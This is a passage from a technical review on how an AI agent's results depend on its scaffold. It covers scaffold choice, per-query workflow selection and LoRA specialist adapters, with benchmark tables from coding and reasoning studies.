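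### One model in several scaffolds

Most of the evidence comes from software repair, because a program can check the result. The SWE-bench benchmarks contain real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent (a model together with its scaffold) solves an issue if its change makes the project's hidden tests pass. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 of these issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. At least one of the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five.

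Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a similar pattern on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to rerun the code behind a research paper and report a result. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) adds a comparison of two scaffolds for a small Qwen model. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

| Model and tasks | Scaffolds | Solved by the best one | Solved by any |
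|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 300 software issues | 5 | 147 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 39 CORE-Bench tasks | 3 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, 39 CORE-Bench tasks | 3 | 38 | 39 |
| Qwen, 411 software issues | 2 | 101 | 138 |

On average scores, the scaffold matters much less than the model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, with the formula

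log-odds of solving a task = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The pair effect is large if a model and a scaffold suit each other unusually well or badly. Most models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the effects of model and scaffold hard to separate, so Bulut repeated the analysis on 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%, though the scaffold's share could be between 2% and 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had five attempts per task, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

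Bulut also predicted the scores of 36 held-out runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared before but never together. The formula's average error was 7.4 points. Predicting each score from the average of the same model's other runs gave an average error of 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold did not help.

Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores between 33.6% and 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. However, the comparison covers fewer scaffolds for the newer model, and a poor scaffold can still greatly lower a strong model's score. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent.

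Scaffolds with similar average success may still suit different tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The remaining 65% combines luck with any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) that agent leaderboards rarely repeat the same task with the same model and scaffold, so leaderboard data cannot separate luck from that tendency.

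### Complementary scaffolds or second attempts

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) made the missing measurement by rerunning models in the same scaffold. On a set of hard coding tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were not the tasks that only that scaffold solved in the second run.

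*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tool-use tasks, tested each combination of model and scaffold three times. Two runs of the same model in different scaffolds disagreed on about 25% of attempts, only 2.7 to 3.5 percentage points more than two runs in the same scaffold.

The excess has a simple meaning. Let p and q be the chances that two scaffolds solve a given task. Two runs of the first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Then

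disagreement between scaffolds − average disagreement between reruns = (p − q)²

An average excess of 3 points therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 17 points between the two scaffolds' chances of success on a task. Always choosing the better scaffold beats the average of the two by half that difference, so perfect selection could add at most about 9 points. That gain is large enough to matter, but a selector would have to know the chances in advance to get all of it.

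Run-to-run variation at rates like these accounts for much of the complementarity in the first table. If 13% of outcomes changed when GPT-4o ran again in its best scaffold, and half of the changes were improvements, one rerun would solve about 20 more issues. Four other scaffolds together added 37. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, and the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Two independent runs, each with an 82% chance of solving any given task, would differ on 11.5 on average. If all three scaffolds failed independently, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of tasks, so luck alone could produce the perfect oracle score. However, Nadgir and colleagues found that the model works differently in different scaffolds. For example, Opus 4.5 read answers off a plotted figure in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. But they ran most combinations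 only once, so it is unclear how many of the 12 differences would recur.

Other single-run comparisons have the same weakness. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), switching GPT-6.1 Sol from Codex CLI to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, made its results worse on 11 of 16 engineering tasks and better on 4. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested three alternatives to mini-SWE-agent on 58 chains of coding tasks, and none raised any model's pass rate.

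### Choosing a scaffold per model or per task type

A good scaffold for one model may be a poor one for another, so an operator should choose the model and the scaffold as a pair. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every CORE-Bench task, while GPT-5.4 had its worst result there. In the tests of compact models, Nemotron solved 88 issues and Qwen 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but in SWE-agent Nemotron solved 79 and Qwen 101. Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely the rankings of models would match between two scaffolds, where 1 is a perfect match. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across nine benchmarks.

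The scaffold also greatly affects price. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice changed token costs by a factor of up to 40, but pass rates by at most 8 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. A single test per model is enough to get both savings, without a selector.

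There is less evidence that different types of task need different scaffolds. *Harness^2* (2026) ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in four scaffolds on office, web and coding tasks. Claude Code was best on office and coding tasks, and Codex was best on web tasks. Using the best scaffold for each type of task would beat using a third scaffold, OpenCode, for everything by 2.8 points on coding, 2.6 on web and 4.5 on office tasks, but it would beat using Claude Code for everything only on web tasks. The paper's own method, which revises the scaffold during the task, beat the best fixed scaffold by about 5 points in each domain but used more computing.

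### A workflow for each query

A workflow is a fixed arrangement of model calls, such as drafting three answers and then asking the model to pick one. Some methods build a new workflow for every query. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) describes one such method, which estimates a query's difficulty and sets the number of steps accordingly, and another that trains a model to assemble workflows from a library of operations.

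Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, asked how much of this customisation is necessary. They took the best workflow found by AFlow, which searches offline for one good workflow for a whole type of task, and compared it with five runs of the same workflow, with AFlow's five best workflows, and with ScoreFlow, which writes a workflow for each query. In the two middle columns, a query counts as solved if any of the five answers is right.

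| Benchmark | Best workflow, once | Best workflow, five times | Five workflows | One written per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 90.30 | 92.45 | 93.87 | 91.48 |
| HumanEval, programming | 99.24 | 99.24 | 100.00 | 98.91 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 96.58 | 96.87 | 97.35 | 97.79 |
| MATH, competition maths | 82.92 | 83.39 | 87.04 | 84.35 |

On DROP, using five different workflows adds 3.57 points, but repeating one workflow adds 2.15, so most of the gain comes from retrying rather than from differences between the workflows. On MATH, repeating adds only 0.47 points and the different workflows add 4.12, so the workflows do suit different problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few reusable workflows cover as many queries as custom ones, or more. That holds on three of the four benchmarks, but the comparison favours the reusable workflows because it leaves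 out the work of recognising the right answer among five.

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBank*, replaced this perfect judge with a real selector. Their method works much like the portfolio builders for solvers:

1. **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier workflows for 30 rounds. In the first seven, workflows with high average scores are the likeliest starting points. After that, each training query has a weight of 1 / (1 + the number of workflows that solve it), and the search favours workflows with a high weighted score. A query that only one workflow solves counts five times as much as a query that nine solve. ScoreFlow joins the finished pool as one more option.
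2. **Reduce.** The method tries every set of one workflow, then every set of two, and so on, until some set solves at least 96% as many training queries as the whole pool.
3. **Select.** A graph neural network predicts a value for each workflow on the new query, and the workflow with the highest prediction runs. The value is

(1 − λ) × performance + λ × (1 − cost)

where both quantities lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a successful workflow with cost 0.5 is worth 0.9 and a successful one with cost 0.1 is worth 0.98.

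Yuan and colleagues compared FlowBank with the single AFlow workflow with the best average. All the workflows ran on GPT-4o mini. The cost columns use the same scale.

| Benchmark | AFlow score | AFlow cost | FlowBank score | FlowBank cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.99 | 2.77 | 69.34 | 1.78 |
| AMC, competition maths | 63.77 | 4.86 | 67.94 | 2.49 |
| MBPP, programming | 83.77 | 0.57 | 84.26 | 1.62 |
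| DROP | 80.26 | 1.02 | 83.49 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.61 | 0.89 | 67.40 | 1.52 |

FlowBank led by about 3 points on average and cost about 15% less. On DROP, where the costs were closest, it led by 3.2 points. On programming, it gained half a point at nearly three times the cost, so the single workflow is the better choice there. The gain seems to come from selection. On AMC, FlowBank scored 61.07 when limited to one workflow, below AFlow, and 67.94 when it could choose among five.

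Results from a version that selected from the whole pool show how much harder selection is than building a portfolio. On MATH, the oracle scored 92.04 with the whole pool and 83.74 with the reduced one. The real selector scored 68.11 with the whole pool and 69.34 with the reduced one, which was still 14 points below the oracle. Extra options can hurt a workflow selector, as they can hurt SATzilla.

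### Three ways to run one model

A model can also answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (October 2026) adds a third option, which is to change the computation inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a "program" skips some of them or runs a short block of them twice. The researchers searched for a good program for each of 49 MMLU subjects, using ten solved examples per subject, then tested seven models on 20 further questions per subject.

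| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer immediately | 66.0% |
| Always reason first | 69.2% |
| Best selection rule | 71.2% |
| Best way per subject, in hindsight | 74.2% |
| Oracle, best way per question | 81.6% |

The best rule keeps the reasoned answer unless the model is more confident in another answer by a set margin. Confidence is the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Using the rule requires running all three methods, so it doesn't save any computing.

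The rule's remaining gap is 0.84 compared with always reasoning, but that is a weak baseline, because two of the seven models did better when they answered immediately and one did best with its programs. Using the best single method for each model would average 70.7%. The rule beats that by half a point, for a remaining gap of 0.95. Choosing the best method for each subject in hindsight looks better, but each choice rests on only 20 questions. If three methods were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the best of them on 20 questions would score about 79% on average.

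To measure how much of the oracle's lead is luck, the researchers used a "transferable oracle", which counts a program only if it is right twice, as Lee did with models. They tested successive training versions of two small models, OLMo-3 and SmolLM3, rather than the seven models in the table. The transferable oracle scored 18 to 24 points above the usual way of running OLMo-3 at every stage, and 6 to 19 points above it for SmolLM3. An ordinary oracle scored 16 to 26 points above the transferable one during early training and 4 to 10 points above it after fine-tuning.

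The paper calls the transferable oracle a conservative floor, but luck can still inflate its score when it chooses among ten programs, as it can with ten models. Some of the lead is probably real, but it is hard to use. OLMo-3's median confidence in its answers rose from about 0.6 early in training to between 0.97 and 0.99 after fine-tuning. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its confidence scores differ too little to help a selection rule much.

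### Training a specialist for each cluster

Fine-tuning a whole model for every sub-class would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the model's weights W unchanged and trains a small correction:

new weights = W + A × Bᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices with r columns each, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, the adapter in the study below is about 0.39% the size of its 2-billion-parameter model, so many adapters can share one copy of the model.

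In *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether adapters for clusters of tasks beat one adapter trained on everything. Their method, ELREA, first trains a general adapter on the pooled data. It then computes the direction in which each training instruction would push the adapter's weights, and groups instructions with similar directions into 8 to 10 clusters. For each cluster, it trains a copy of the general adapter further on that cluster's data. ELREA runs each new query through all the adapters and combines their predictions, giving more weight to adapters whose cluster's direction is similar to the query's. If the query's direction isn't similar to any cluster's, the general adapter gets more weight.

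The main test used a 2-billion-parameter model and four sets of maths problems. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter on the pooled data | 18.61 | 26.39 |
| One adapter per known dataset | 19.01 | 26.24 |
| Four adapters on the pooled data, averaged | 19.55 | 27.06 |
| ELREA with clusters based on the text | 19.46 | 26.94 |
| ELREA with random clusters | 20.30 | 26.87 |
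| ELREA | 20.41 | 27.33 |

ELREA beat the pooled adapter by 1.80 points at rank 8, but random clusters gave 1.69 points of that gain. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from averaging several adapters and from additional training that the pooled adapter did not get. At rank 64, the clustering contributed 0.46 points. Even with perfect labels, training one adapter per dataset helped little, scoring 0.40 points above the pooled adapter at rank 8 and 0.15 below it at rank 64. ELREA also did better when it combined more adapters for each query, which is evidence against sending each query to a single specialist.

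The number of clusters involves the same trade-off as the number of solvers in a portfolio. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) kept the amount of validation data fixed and varied the number of clusters used to choose adapters. An intermediate number worked best, because large clusters mixed different tasks and small ones gave noisy estimates. Fewer clusters worked better for unfamiliar inputs.

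Specialist prompts have stronger results. In *ReCreate*, by Hao and colleagues, an agent reads the logs of failed and successful attempts in one domain and rewrites the scaffold for that domain. In data analysis, for example, it may add a rule to test a prediction on data held out of training. With about 20 training tasks per domain, the new scaffolds beat human-written ones by an average of 8.7 points with GPT-4o mini and 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On software issues, going from 20 to 50 training tasks raised the score from 57.4% to 60.4%, and 100 tasks added only another 0.4 points. But because the comparison was with human-written scaffolds, the gain may come from automatic rewriting rather than from specialising by domain.

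### Specialists against one general model

The adapter results do not support the main argument for specialists, which is that a small model that does one job well could replace a large general one and use less computing. ELREA with a 2-billion-parameter model reached 27.3% on the maths problems, while a newer 9-billion-parameter model with one pooled adapter reached 61.2%. ELREA also runs the small model 9 to 11 times for each word it writes, so it needs about as much computing as a single model with 18 to 22 billion parameters.

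A second argument, with better evidence, is that specialising helps weak models most. On the 9-billion-parameter model, ELREA's gain over a pooled adapter shrank to 0.49 points at rank 8 and 0.21 at rank 64. In the October study, programs fitted to each task raised a weak 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of abstract puzzles from 27.1% to 42.9%, but lowered a stronger model's from 73.3% to 69.9%. Specialising is therefore most useful when an operator has to use a small model, for example because the data cannot leave a device.

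Better general models can also make a specialist obsolete. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised one scaffold's score from 49.0% to 73.2%. That gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for the older model. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so its owner must retrain it for each new model. A scaffold can often be kept, and its prompts and tools are easier to revise.

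Having little data in each cluster is less of a problem when specialists start from a general adapter, as in ELREA. It still makes choosing among the specialists harder, especially for unfamiliar inputs. Recognising the boundaries between kinds of input is a more serious problem. FlowBank's selector stayed far below its oracle on queries from a single benchmark, and the confidence rule barely beat using one fixed method for each model.

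A fixed scaffold for each task class is the defensible choice for long jobs when the class is known before the job starts and its needs make the general scaffold fail predictably. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example. A model with a small context window can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a coding agent running on it soon fills the window with old tool results. Lewis changed a scaffold to shorten these results as the window filled and to intervene when the agent stalled or repeated itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the number of software issues solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

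That gain is too large to be explained by chance differences between runs. If a rerun changed 13% of the outcomes, it would affect about 22 issues, and the gains and losses would mostly cancel. The changed scaffold also helped three other models without further tuning. The operator doesn't need a selector either, because the window size and the kind of job are known before the agent starts.
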